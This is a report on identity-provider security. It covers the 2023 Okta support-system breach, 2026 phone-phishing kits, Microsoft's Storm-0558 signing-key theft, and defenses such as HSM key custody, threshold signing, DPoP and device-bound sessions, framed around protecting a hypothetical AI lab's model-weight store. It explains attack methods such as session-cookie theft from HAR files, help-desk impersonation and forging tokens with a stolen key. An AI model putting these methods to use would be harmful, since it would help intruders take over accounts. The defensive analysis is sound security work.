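To reproduce a fault, Okta's support staff often ask the customer to record a browser session. The recording, called an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, contains the traffic between the browser and the site, including session cookies. If an administrator records a fault in the Okta console and uploads the file, anyone who opens it before the session expires can use the cookies to take over the administrator's session.

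From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to the system where Okta kept these files. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, traces the access to a service account that could view and update support cases. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password had been saved to that profile. Bradbury infers that the password most likely leaked through a compromise of the employee's Google account or personal device.

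The intruder opened files belonging to 134 customers and used session tokens from those files to hijack the sessions of five customers. Okta investigated for 14 days without seeing the downloads because its investigators searched only the log entries for files opened from within support cases. The intruder had used a separate Files tab, which produced a different kind of log entry.

On 13 October, BeyondTrust, a security company and one of the five, gave Okta an IP address that the attacker had used. Okta searched for it and found the service account on 16 October. The next day, Okta disabled the account and revoked the tokens in the stolen files it knew about. On 18 October, it discovered that its logs did not cover the attacker's final hours, and on 19 October it found more stolen files and revoked their tokens too.

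This sequence probably explains why Cloudflare and Okta disagree over dates. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, wrote that the attacker still had access to Okta's support system on 18 October, a day after Okta says it ended that access. Cloudflare based this on an attack on its own Okta tenant that day, but the attacker could have used a token copied earlier from a file that Okta had not yet found.

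On 28 September, the intruder had also run a report listing the names and email addresses of all the support system's users. Okta's investigators discovered this when they recreated his reports and noticed that his copy of this one was larger than theirs, because he had removed the filters. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) says that nearly all of Okta's customers were affected, except those in certain US government environments with a separate support system. The page now says that 99.6 percent of the entries had no contact details beyond a name and an email address, but KrebsOnSecurity reported Okta's figure at the time as nearly 97 percent.

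The list of names was also dangerous, though less obviously than the stolen sessions, because many of those users administer their company's tenant and sign in to the support system with the same accounts. Anyone planning to phone help desks or administrators could use the list to choose whom to call and whom to impersonate.

### How three customers noticed before Okta

1Password, which makes a password manager, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security Incident report* (2023) says that on 29 September a member of the IT team received an email about a list of administrators they had not requested. The attacker had requested the list from Okta using the employee's session. The attacker had also changed and activated an existing connection to 1Password's Google environment, so that Google could act as an identity provider for 1Password's Okta tenant. Okta had blocked an attempt to open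 the employee's dashboard. The attacker returned on 2 October and tried to sign in through Google, but failed because 1Password had removed the connection.

1Password's investigators reproduced the attack using the cookies in the HAR file, so they knew the file was enough to carry it out. But Okta's logs indicated that nobody had opened the file before the attack. To test the logging, the investigators downloaded the file from the support case, which produced a log entry. They had no way to know that access through the Files tab produced a different one. Their main theory became malware on the employee's laptop, although a scan found nothing, and they spent time ruling out the hotel Wi-Fi the employee had used to upload the file. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 1Password had been assured that there was no unauthorized access on Okta's side.

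On 2 October, a BeyondTrust administrator uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request. Within 30 minutes, an attacker was using the session cookie it contained from a Malaysian internet address linked to anonymizing services. BeyondTrust allowed access to the administrator console only from devices it managed, which kept the attacker out of the console (BeyondTrust, 2023). But Okta's API accepted the cookie without applying that rule, and the attacker used it to create an account with a name similar to those of BeyondTrust's service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring flagged an administrator session with no corresponding sign-in, and staff disabled the new account before the attacker could use it.

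The administrator signed in with a phishing-resistant security key, but the attacker copied the session after sign-in, when the key could no longer protect it. Because of the key, BeyondTrust could rule out a phishing page, and it suspected Okta within a day. BeyondTrust told Okta of its suspicion on 2 October and again on the 3rd, 11th and 13th. Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy chief information security officer, told KrebsOnSecurity that Okta at first believed the alert had not come from a breach of its own systems.

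Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the attacker used an open administrator session and compromised two employee accounts. Cloudflare's security team detected the attacker more than 24 hours before Okta notified the company. Zaman and colleagues credit real-time detection, a quick response and the separation of the production network from the systems the attacker had reached. They do not name a specific setting that blocked the session, so the evidence for what stopped the attacker is thinner than at the other two companies. Cloudflare believed it had contained the attack but, as TechTarget later reported, the intruder got further with credentials the company had failed to change.

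### What Okta's remedies would have changed

Okta later blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its own laptops, which would have closed the likely route to the service account's password. Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, argued that Okta should also have limited which IP addresses could access the account. With that limit, an outsider could not have logged in with the password alone.

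Okta introduced a feature for customers that makes administrators sign in again when their session appears on a different network. The attacker reached 1Password's tenant through a rented server and BeyondTrust's through the Malaysian address, so the feature would probably have interrupted both sessions. Okta identifies a network by a number assigned to its operator, so a thief using an address from the same operator passes the check. Okta later added a stricter option that ends the session whenever the address changes. Binding the session cryptographically to the administrator's device would be stronger than either.

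The table compares Okta's main remedies against the two kinds of attack.

| Remedy | Session copied from a HAR file | Help-desk reset of an administrator |
|---|---|---|
| New sign-in when the session changes network | Stops most thieves | No effect; the caller starts a session of his own |
| Sessions end after 12 hours, or 15 minutes without use | Leaves less time; a thief who acts at once still gets in | No effect |
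| Fresh authentication for protected actions | Blocks changes on the protected list, but not reading | Little effect; the caller has enrolled his own factor |
| Administrator roles granted for a limited time, on approval | Helps once the role has lapsed | Stops him if the approver refuses |
| Help-desk role that excludes administrators | No effect | Stops the reset |

It is unclear whether the 15-minute limit would have protected BeyondTrust, because the attacker arrived within half an hour of the upload and the administrator may still have been using the session. At 1Password, requiring a fresh authentication would have stopped the attacker from activating the Google connection, if 1Password had applied the requirement to that action.

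Okta describes this protection as a feature of the administrator console, but BeyondTrust's attacker had already switched to the API, so customers should test whether their settings cover both. Okta also lets customers restrict the networks from which software can use an API token, but this would not have stopped BeyondTrust's attacker, who had a browser cookie instead.

A customer could also have protected itself without any new feature by deleting the cookies from the HAR file before uploading it. Bradbury's *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* recommends this as a general practice, but it depends on every administrator remembering to do it while trying to get a fault repaired. Signing out after making the recording would be a sensible extra precaution, if signing out ends the session on the server.

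### Telephone phishing of employees, 2026

In the 2023 attacks, callers phoned the help desk and pretended to be employees, whereas in 2026 they more often phone employees and pretend to be from the help desk.

The Hacker News (2026) summarizes findings by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, about a group it labels UNC6661. In early and mid-January, the group's callers told employees to update their multi-factor authentication settings and sent them to a page that collected their credentials. The attackers then registered their own device as a second factor and copied data from the employers' cloud applications. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) links these intrusions to extortion under the name ShinyHunters and says the fake pages carried the victim company's branding. Some of the extortionists also harassed the victims' staff. Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026)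 adds that the series of intrusions included an earlier campaign against Okta customers.

The attackers don't need an administrator for this, because at many companies an ordinary employee can open customer records and shared documents.

Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes the phishing software that callers rent. The caller controls which page appears in the victim's browser while they talk. If the real sign-in page requires a code, the caller switches the fake page to one that requests it. If the real page sends a prompt to the victim's phone, the caller tells the victim to expect it. Help Net Security's *Okta users under attack* (2026) reports that attackers use at least two such custom kits against users of Google, Microsoft, Okta and cryptocurrency companies.

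Many companies adopted number matching because people were approving prompts by reflex, but it does not stop these calls. The real sign-in page displays a number that the user has to enter on a phone, and the caller, who has that page open, can tell the user the number. Security keys do not have this weakness, nor do passkeys, which are similar credentials that can be stored on a phone or computer. Attackers have adapted to these too. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a kit whose operators probably trick users into approving the registration of the attacker's passkey, which the attacker can then use to sign in as the user.

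By July, the tools for these attacks had become easier to buy. Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (2026) examines Work Panel, a console designed for sale to many operators. An operator can register a domain, copy a company's branding and set up a new phishing site with one button each, and can start a campaign within minutes. Okta obtained this material from what it calls a sensitive source, so outsiders can't easily check it. Okta also sells the phishing-resistant sign-in that it recommends. However, Mandiant's account of the January intrusions independently supports Okta's description of the basic method.

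If one of these callers reached Ines at Larkfield, a rule that accepts only security keys would protect her sign-in. The caller would then look for an exception, such as a recovery code or an enrolment page that accepts a text message, so Larkfield has to protect key registration as strictly as sign-in, for example by requiring an existing key or a visit in person.

### The dispute over renting the root of trust

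Security specialists call the identity provider a company's root of trust because the company's other access checks depend on it. After the 2023 breach, ITPro's *Everything we know so far about Okta's data breach* quoted a complaint on social media that too many organizations had "outsourced their root of trust" and had no way to detect abuse. According to the post, the breach came to light only because the attacker had picked top-tier organizations that caught him.

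Okta's timeline largely supports the last point. Of the five customers with hijacked sessions, three reported suspicious activity to Okta before it found the service account, and Cloudflare discovered the attack on its systems before Okta notified it. Okta notified the remaining customer on 18 October, after following up on a lead from BeyondTrust. The three customers that published reports of the attack all sell security products. An ordinary company might well have deleted an unexpected email like the one 1Password received without investigating it.

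Customers still have some means of detecting an attack. 1Password and BeyondTrust both caught the attacker through events in their own Okta tenants. They couldn't see into Okta's support system, so they depended on Okta's reading of its logs, which was wrong. 1Password also found that some of the attacker's actions, such as viewing groups, had left no entries in the log available to it. An editor's note in SANS's *Okta Discloses Support System Breach* (2023) advises companies not to outsource identity without their own plan for detecting a compromise.

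There is good evidence that few companies would do better running their own identity provider. At the time of the breach, 6 percent of Okta's customers, more than 1,000 organizations, did not require a second factor even for their administrators, though they only had to change a setting to do so. A company that runs its own provider has to make that decision as well as patch the servers, guard the signing key and watch the logs. Such work often goes undone, as the long-neglected krbtgt passwords on live Active Directory networks show. Okta has since moved to enforce multi-factor authentication for its administrator applications, and lists this among its security improvements (Okta, 2024).

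Running an identity provider in-house would not have helped against the callers either. In 2023 they persuaded help desks run by customers or their contractors to reset administrators' authentication factors, and those help desks could have made the same mistake with any product. An in-house provider would have avoided the HAR-file theft, because there would have been no outside support system storing customers' session tokens.

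For most companies, the reply is more convincing than the charge, as long as they keep their own copy of the tenant's logs and somebody reads the alerts. The reply is weaker for a frontier lab, because the lab can afford specialists and a rented provider comes with support staff, contractors and procedures that the lab can't inspect. The lab can also make different decisions for different systems. Larkfield could rent sign-in for email and its ordinary applications and still refuse to let a support desk, whether an outside company's or its own, decide who can open the weight store.

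## Keeping and rotating token-signing keys since the 2023 Microsoft key theft

A company that rents its identity provider also relies on the provider to guard the signing key. In 2023, an espionage group with ties to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft key to read other people's email. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government report, explains why relying parties still accepted the key seven years later. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys rarely and by hand, and stopped in 2021 after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. It had planned to retire this key in March 2021 but postponed doing so, and no system alerted staff to old keys still in use.

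Microsoft signs tokens for consumer and work accounts with different keys, so a stolen consumer key should not have given access to work mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the failure to September 2018, when the company began publishing both sets of public keys in one place. Its software library checked that a signature matched a published key but left each application to check that the key was the right kind for the account. The mail systems began using the shared list in 2022, and their developers assumed that the library made both checks. Storm-0558 could therefore use the consumer key to forge a token for essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online. It got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, as well as 503 related personal accounts.

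Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft first wrote that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails) that staff had moved to the corporate network. In March 2024, Microsoft added that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It still thinks operational errors let the key out of the signing environment and that the group reached it through an engineer's compromised account. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft doesn't know how or when the theft happened, and the Board could not rule out that the group took other keys.

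### How a provider should keep its signing key

The crash-dump theory is unproven, but a server that holds a private key in ordinary memory can leave copies of it in dumps and backups that nobody thinks of as secret. Suppose Larkfield runs its own identity provider. To avoid such leaks, it would manage each signing key in six steps.

1. Larkfield generates the key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and does the cryptographic work itself.
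2. It marks the key as non-exportable, so the module returns signatures but never the readable key.
3. It gives only one program, the signing service, permission to use the module. This service runs on its own machines, apart from the sign-in pages, the administrators' console and the support tools.
4. It creates separate keys for separate purposes, such as one for office applications and another for the weight store.
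5. Software replaces each key on a fixed schedule.
6. Once the last token signed with an old key has expired, software destroys every copy of that key and logs the destruction.

The second step conflicts with the need for backups and spare servers. The draft NIST report *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends encrypting backup copies under another key that stays in a hardware module, and having two or more people present whenever staff handle key material by hand. Larkfield could avoid copying keys by giving each site its own and publishing all the public keys, but it would then have more keys to track.

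Microsoft had already separated its consumer and enterprise keys when Storm-0558 attacked, so the fourth step does not work unless relying parties enforce it. Larkfield's weight store should hold the identifier of the one key it accepts and reject tokens signed with any other key, including others from Larkfield's own provider. Staff can test this by presenting a token signed with the office key and confirming that the store rejects it.

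### Why an intruder may not need to copy the key

A hardware security module would block the step in Golden SAML where the attacker exports the key from the federation server. It does much less against an intruder who takes over the signing service. The intruder can send the module the contents of any token, or more often a hash of them, and get back a valid signature. The module cannot check whether the user named in the token signed in.

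The module still limits him, because he can sign only while he has access to the service, and each request can leave an entry in the module's log. But he could prepare for losing access by having tokens signed with start times several weeks ahead, storing them on his own computer and using each one when its time comes. Larkfield would therefore have to replace the key after removing him, even if it was certain that he never copied it.

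Larkfield could reduce this risk by moving more of the decision to sign into the protected environment. The signing service could verify the response from Ines's security key itself, instead of relying on another server to confirm that she has signed in, and refuse to sign any token that starts in the future or lasts more than an hour. An intruder on the sign-in server then couldn't get a signature without her security key. These checks fail if the intruder controls the signing service, so it should run as little code as possible. They also would not have stopped the callers who added their own identity provider to Okta tenants in 2023, because Okta itself issued those tokens.

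### Finding forged tokens in the issuance records

Defenders can look for forged tokens at any provider much as they do with AD FS, by comparing the tokens the provider issued with those that relying parties accepted. Suppose Larkfield's provider records a fingerprint (a hash) of every token it issues, and the weight store records a fingerprint of every token it accepts. If the provider's log shows three tokens issued for the store but the store accepted four, the token with no matching fingerprint is either a forgery or one whose log entry the provider lost.

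Comparing complete fingerprints is safer than comparing token identifiers, because a forger could reuse a genuine token's identifier. A token that was issued but never accepted is harmless, since some people close the browser before the token reaches its destination. A token accepted twice probably means somebody stole a genuine one. The comparison fails if the intruder can write to the provider's log, so Larkfield should send the records to a system that the provider's administrators can't edit.

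The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion through a custom alert on the log of which applications opened its mailboxes, a log Microsoft offered only with a premium license. After the State Department reported it, Microsoft looked for tokens signed with the 2016 key. Its identity system no longer signed anything with that key, so every such token was forged. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself if it had checked for tokens that its own systems would not have produced.

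Comparing logs afterwards may be too late, because a thief could copy the weights before anyone looks at the results. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a way to check tokens in advance, called back-channel presentation. The user's browser gives the relying party only a short reference, and the relying party collects the token directly from the provider. A forger has no reference to offer because the provider never issued his token. Larkfield's code repository already works this way, through the authorization code flow. Most SAML applications do not, because they accept an assertion straight from the browser. With back-channel presentation, nobody can sign in to the weight store while the provider is down.

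### How long a withdrawn key keeps working

A provider publishes a list of its current public keys, which relying parties use to verify signatures. Few fetch the list at every sign-in. If each keeps its copy for up to C hours, a relying party that fetched the list just before the provider removed a stolen key will keep accepting tokens signed with that key for nearly C hours. If the relying parties refresh at evenly spread times, the share that still accepts the key t hours after its removal is 1 − t/C. With C = 24, that is three quarters after 6 hours and half after 12.

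Suppose Larkfield removes a stolen key at 09:00 on Wednesday, its tokens last one hour, and its code repository keeps people signed in for 12 hours.

| What the thief can do | Latest time | Hours after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in with a newly forged token | 09:00 Thursday | C = 24 |
| Go on using a one-hour token, at a service that checked its signature just before 09:00 and does not check again | 10:00 Thursday | C + 1 = 25 |
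| Go on using a repository session opened just before 09:00 | 21:00 Thursday | C + 12 = 36 |

The middle row holds only if the service rejects any token with a lifetime over one hour, because a forger can set any expiry time. A service that verifies the signature at every request would stop accepting the token at 09:00, when it drops the key.

The repository's session outlasts the key because it depends only on the repository's own cookie, so shortening token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes would not affect it. Cutting C to one hour would reduce the three figures to 1, 2 and 13, and most of what remained would be the session's own lifetime. To end the session sooner, Larkfield needs a way to withdraw it directly. Microsoft had the same difficulty in 2023, when it had to revoke the stolen key and also clear cached data in other systems to invalidate the credentials derived from the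 key.

A planned replacement takes longer than an emergency one because Larkfield doesn't want to lock anyone out. It publishes the new key 24 hours before using it, so that every relying party has a copy. It then signs only with the new key and leaves the old one on the list for one more hour, until the last old token expires. The slowest relying party may take another 24 hours to drop the old key, so the change takes up to 49 hours. In an emergency, Larkfield can switch at once if it has already published a spare key that the thief could not have taken.

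Replacing keys regularly also limits the value of an unnoticed theft. If Larkfield signs with each key for 30 days, a thief who copies one on the first day can use it for at most 31 days and an hour. Storm-0558's key was still valid after seven years. But a thief who still has the access he used to copy the first key can copy the next one too.

### The NIST draft of December 2025

A US executive order directed NIST to write guidelines on access tokens and cloud providers' keys, according to Wiley Connect's *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*. In response, NIST published Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft on 22 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. NIST still listed it as an initial public draft in May 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version since. The guidelines are voluntary for federal agencies and their cloud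 suppliers unless a policy or contract requires them.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid base the protection a key needs on the government's rating of the system it opens. They require a hardware security module for systems rated high. For moderate systems, they also allow a secure processor built into the server, or confidential computing, which runs software in encrypted memory that the host machine's operating system can't read. They warn that confidential computing exposes more to attack than dedicated hardware does. They accept keys protected by software alone only for systems rated low.

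They also set a maximum period for signing with one key:

| Where the key is | What it can sign for | Longest use |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, shared key | Several customers' tenants | 30 days |
| Cloud provider, separate key for each customer | One tenant | 3 months |
| The organization's own system | That organization alone | 1 year |

A key that can open more customers' systems therefore has a shorter life. That reasoning fits a government with many agencies better than an AI lab. Larkfield's own key would fall in the last row, even though it might open the weight store. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also tell organizations to consider how sensitive the protected data is, which would justify replacing the weight store's key much more often, such as every 30 days. If replacement is automatic, the extra changes should take little work.

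NIST's draft recommends that tokens last no more than one hour, and that high-risk applications use single-use tokens. A relying party that receives a token with a missing or wrong audience should reject it and raise an alert. The draft also requires that a key made for one group of customers not work for another, which would have prevented the attackers from using a consumer key to read State Department email. These numbers may change, because NIST asked reviewers about key periods, token lifetimes and hardware requirements.

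A lab that runs its own identity provider may find that the software doesn't replace signing keys automatically. In *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, Łaskawiec (2026) compared the draft with Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity provider, and found that the project's backlog already included a request for this feature. Until the developers add it, a lab using Keycloak would have to automate key replacement itself.

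### What Microsoft has changed

In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it now generates, stores and automatically rotates its consumer and Entra ID signing keys in its managed HSM service, TechTarget reported. The change covered its public and US government clouds. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, added that the company had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines and was moving the Entra ID service. By November 2025, it had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens.

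Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, gives no newer figure for signing keys. It reports 98.7 percent for "cross-boundary credential isolation," which appears to concern keeping credentials for one environment from working in another. A companion page, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), reports that three security objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete, and twelve more have made significant progress.

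All of these figures come from Microsoft, so customers have to take them largely on trust. The move to hardware addresses the most likely ways the 2016 key could have leaked, and automatic rotation would have retired that key years before anyone misused it. The percentage of machines moved doesn't show how well Microsoft would detect an intruder who requested tokens from the signing service, a route that becomes more attractive as keys get harder to copy.

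### Splitting the key between servers

Another approach is to divide the signing key among several servers so that none of them can sign alone. In RSA, a common signature method, the signer raises a number representing the message to a secret power d and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number N. If three servers hold secret numbers that add up to d, each can raise the message number to its own secret power. Multiplying the three results and again keeping the remainder gives the complete signature.

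With toy values, let N = 33, d = 7 and the message be 2. The signature is the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 33, which is 29. Three servers holding 2, 4 and 1 compute 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16 and 2¹ = 2, which multiply to 128, so no server ever needs to hold d itself. The servers can also change their numbers to 3, 2 and 2, which still add up to 7. A thief who copied the first server's old number and later steals the other two servers' new ones gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 instead of 7, and can't use it to sign.

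PASTA, a 2018 design by Agrawal and colleagues, applies a divided key to single sign-on with passwords. A chosen number of servers, say two out of three, must cooperate to check a password and produce a token. An intruder in one server can't forge tokens or use its data to test password guesses offline. The researchers measured an overhead of 1 to 5 percent over a single server when the traffic crossed the internet. But PASTA has no way to make a server safe again after a break-in, so a patient attacker could collect the shares of the key one by one.

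PESTO, which Baum and colleagues presented in 2020, also changes the shares regularly. It stays secure unless an attacker controls all the servers at the same time, but every server must be working before anyone can sign in. It produces ordinary signed tokens, so relying parties would need no new software. Both designs are still research, and no large commercial provider is known to use either.

For Larkfield, the hard part would be keeping the servers independent of one another. If one web server checks Ines's security key and the other three rely on its result, an intruder on that web server can get all three to sign. Each server therefore has to check her key itself. If the three servers had the same administrators and software, an attacker who compromised one could probably compromise the others too.

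### Requiring a second signature

Relying parties can instead require signatures from two separate organizations. *OpenPubkey* (Heilman, Mugnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this. Ines's laptop creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key into the nonce that it sends to the identity provider. The provider signs the token, including the nonce, without needing any changes. The token links Ines to a key that only her laptop holds. A second party, the co-signer, then checks Ines's identity independently and adds its own signature. If the weight store requires both signatures, a thief who has the provider's key also needs the co-signer's key to get in.

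Larkfield would have to modify the weight store to check the second signature. It would also have to run the co-signer or pay another company to run it, and nobody could sign in while either the identity provider or the co-signer was down. Cloudflare, which bought the company behind OpenPubkey, released an open-source tool in 2025 that lets engineers use OpenPubkey to log in to servers. That tool works without a co-signer, so its release is little evidence of how well co-signing works in practice.

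Larkfield could get much of the same protection for a dozen people by having the weight store check their security keys directly, as NIST's FAL3 allows. Galluzzo and Regenscheid expect few systems to use FAL3 because it is inconvenient for users, but they consider it viable where a relying party has particular reason to fear forged tokens.

*EL PASSO* (Zhang, Król and colleagues, 2020) describes a single sign-on system in which the provider cannot sign in as an existing user. The user's browser holds a secret, which the provider certifies every few days without ever learning it. The browser then proves to each relying party that it holds a certified secret. Each relying party recognizes an account by a value derived from the secret, so a thief with the provider's signing key could open new accounts but not enter existing ones. Signing in took about 250 milliseconds on a laptop.

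But the provider sends the browser the program that handles the secret. Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider follows the protocol, but an intruder who had taken over its servers could send out an altered program that copies each user's secret to him.

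## Tying sessions to devices and withdrawing access early, 2018–2026

A thief who can copy a live session doesn't need a signing key. The victim's security key doesn't stop the thief either, because the site checks it only at sign-in, as the 2023 thefts of HAR files from Okta's support system showed.

text/plain's *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023), a post by a manager who worked on Microsoft's Edge browser, traces such thefts to a single cause: nothing stops a token from working on a different device from the one that received it. Cloud software made this worse. When a company's servers were reachable only from its own network, an outsider could do little with a stolen token, but a cloud application accepts it from anywhere. Employees can exploit the same weakness. One of the dozen people who can read Larkfield's weight store could copy their own session to a home computer that the lab doesn't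 monitor.

Engineers have tried two remedies. One ties the token to a key on the user's device, so a copy won't work elsewhere. The other lets the identity provider signal relying parties to stop accepting a token before it expires.

### Token Binding and why browsers dropped it

Token Binding grew out of Channel ID, an earlier Chrome feature. The browser kept a separate private key for each site and proved it held the key when opening an encrypted connection. The site tied its cookie to that key and refused the cookie on any connection made without the key. Chrome's developers said in their notice *Intent to Ship* that they planned to turn the feature on by default in version 52, but they never did.

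The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, finalized Token Binding in 2018. That August, while the documents were awaiting publication, Harper (2018), in *Intent to Remove*, announced that Chrome would remove its code for the feature. Fewer than 0.01 percent of encrypted web requests in Chrome had tried to use it, though Harper acknowledged that this was a poor measure of interest because users first had to find a hidden setting. Harper's main reasons were that Token Binding added little security, took a lot of work to maintain and risked breaking websites. Browser extensions and developers' tools rely on being able to copy cookies freely, and Chrome was not designed to stop malware on the user's computer.

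Engineers at Ping Identity, which makes sign-in software, objected. One argued that Token Binding would let an API confirm that a request came from the user's program rather than from a compromised API that had received the same token. Harper replied that each API should have its own token, which the audience check is meant to enforce. Another of the engineers, Brian Campbell, later co-wrote both IETF standards described below.

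The early software also had practical faults. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, stored the private key in an ordinary file next to the cookies, where malware could copy both. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds keys which software can't extract, would have solved that, but some of these chips were so slow that a page could take dozens of seconds to load. According to text/plain, Edge instead used a protected area of Windows and limited the feature to sites that an administrator had listed. Token Binding worked on the connection, so it failed wherever a company's proxy decrypted traffic for inspection. Such proxies are most common in the regulated companies that most wanted the protection. Microsoft removed the feature in Edge 130.

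### Certificates and signed proofs

Programs that call an API can use certificates instead. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020), also known as RFC 8705, describes the method. When the program opens an encrypted connection to the identity provider, it presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The provider puts a hash of the certificate into the access token. When the program later connects to the API, the API checks the certificate used for that connection against the hash and rejects the token if they don't match.

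The API has to request the certificate while the connection is being set up, before it receives the token. An operator who wants certificates from only some callers therefore usually needs two addresses. The method suits servers better than people, because browsers handle client certificates clumsily.

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, moves the proof from the connection into each request. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published it as RFC 9449. Suppose Ines has a program on her laptop that reads Larkfield's code repository. The program creates a key pair and signs a proof when it asks the provider for an access token, and the provider writes a hash of the public key into the token. With every later request, the program sends the token and a new proof, which looks like this when decoded:

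```
header     { "typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256",
             "jwk": { ...the laptop's public key... } }

payload    { "jti": "mB2xQ7...",
             "htm": "GET",
             "htu": "https://code.larkfield.example/files",
             "iat": 1791367200,
             "ath": "fUHyO2...",
             "nonce": "eyJ7S..." }
```

The repository first confirms that the request carries exactly one proof, of the right type, with every required field and an approved signature algorithm. It then checks the contents.

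| Field | Contents | What the check achieves |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The program's public key | Verifies the signature, and must match the key hash in the token |
| `jti` | A random identifier | Lets the server reject a proof it has seen before |
| `htm`, `htu` | The request's method and address | Stops a thief from using the proof for another kind of request or another address |
| `iat` | The time of creation | Lets the server reject old proofs |
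| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Stops a thief from pairing the proof with another token |
| `nonce` (optional) | A value the server issued recently | Stops a thief from making proofs in advance |

The last row matters when an attacker gets a malicious script into a browser-based program's page. The script can't extract a well-protected key, but it can have the browser sign proofs dated several hours ahead, then send them to the attacker with the token. A server that requires a nonce rejects those proofs because the script couldn't have predicted the nonce. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so DPoP still depends on the encrypted connection to prevent changes to the body.

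Both methods remain IETF proposed standards. Either one protects a token only if the provider, the program and the API all implement it. An API that does not check the key hash will accept the token as an ordinary bearer token.

### Device Bound Session Credentials

Neither method protects an ordinary website's cookie, which is what most session thieves steal. In April 2024, Google announced Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a replacement for Token Binding that it and Microsoft designed as an open web standard. If Larkfield's code repository adopted DBSC, the repository and Ines's browser would work as follows.

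1. After Ines signs in, the repository asks the browser to register the session. The browser creates a key pair in the laptop's TPM and sends the public key to the repository's registration address.
2. The repository stores the public key and sets a cookie that lasts, say, ten minutes.
3. When the cookie expires, the browser holds back Ines's next request and contacts the repository's refresh address, which replies with a random challenge.
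4. The TPM signs the challenge. The repository verifies the signature with the stored public key and sets a new ten-minute cookie, and the browser sends the waiting request.

A thief who copies the cookie can use it for at most ten minutes. The browser needs the TPM only at each refresh, so a slow one is much less of a problem than it was under Token Binding. The exchange uses normal web requests, so the rest of the site can keep reading cookies as before.

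Chrome's developers changed their position on malware between the two designs. In 2018, Harper considered it outside Chrome's threat model. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) name malware as the typical cause of session theft and conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent the theft on any operating system. They report a "significant reduction in session theft" for the sessions Google has protected this way but give no figure, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect. No comparable measurement appears to exist for the other methods.

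Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, dates Chrome's support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) on Windows from version 145, while Ackerman and colleagues, in an April 2026 post, give version 146 and promise a macOS version later. On 28 May 2026, Google announced general availability on Windows in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, with protection on by default for users of Google Workspace, its office software. Other websites have to build their own registration and refresh endpoints.

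Single sign-on still leaves a gap, because a provider that protects its own session does not protect the repository's session. Google is developing an extension that would tie an application's session to the same device key as the provider's. Until it is ready, Larkfield would have to ask each application's supplier whether its session cookie is tied to a device.

### Microsoft's token protection

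Microsoft protects a token issued earlier in the sign-in process. When a user registers a device with Entra ID, the device receives a Primary Refresh Token, a long-lived token that it uses to get tokens for individual applications. Microsoft ties this token cryptographically to the device. An administrator can turn on token protection, which makes Entra ID reject sign-in tokens that aren't tied to a device this way.

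In August 2026, Microsoft's token protection covered only some devices and applications. Entra Diff's *Token Protection* (2026), from a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists Windows devices and installed applications that use Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and two remote-desktop services. Support for Apple devices was in preview and excluded browser-based applications, according to Entra Diff's *Token Protection Deployment Guide* (2026). Support for web applications on Windows was also in preview, and Entra Diff lists only selected applications that manage resources in Microsoft's cloud. To protect these, an organization has to move sign-in from the browser to a separate program on the device.

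Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) explains that the aim is to stop a thief with a stolen refresh token from requesting access tokens. The access token remains a bearer token. Microsoft put a separate feature on its roadmap that would protect access tokens and application cookies by checking that the request comes through an approved network.

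### How a provider withdraws a token early

A relying party could check every token with the provider before accepting it, but then each request would depend on the provider. Shortening token lifetimes is simpler, but Microsoft tried it and found that it made applications less reliable without removing the risk. It then introduced continuous access evaluation, in which Entra ID notifies relying parties of events affecting a user. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the public preview to October 2020 and general availability to January 2022.

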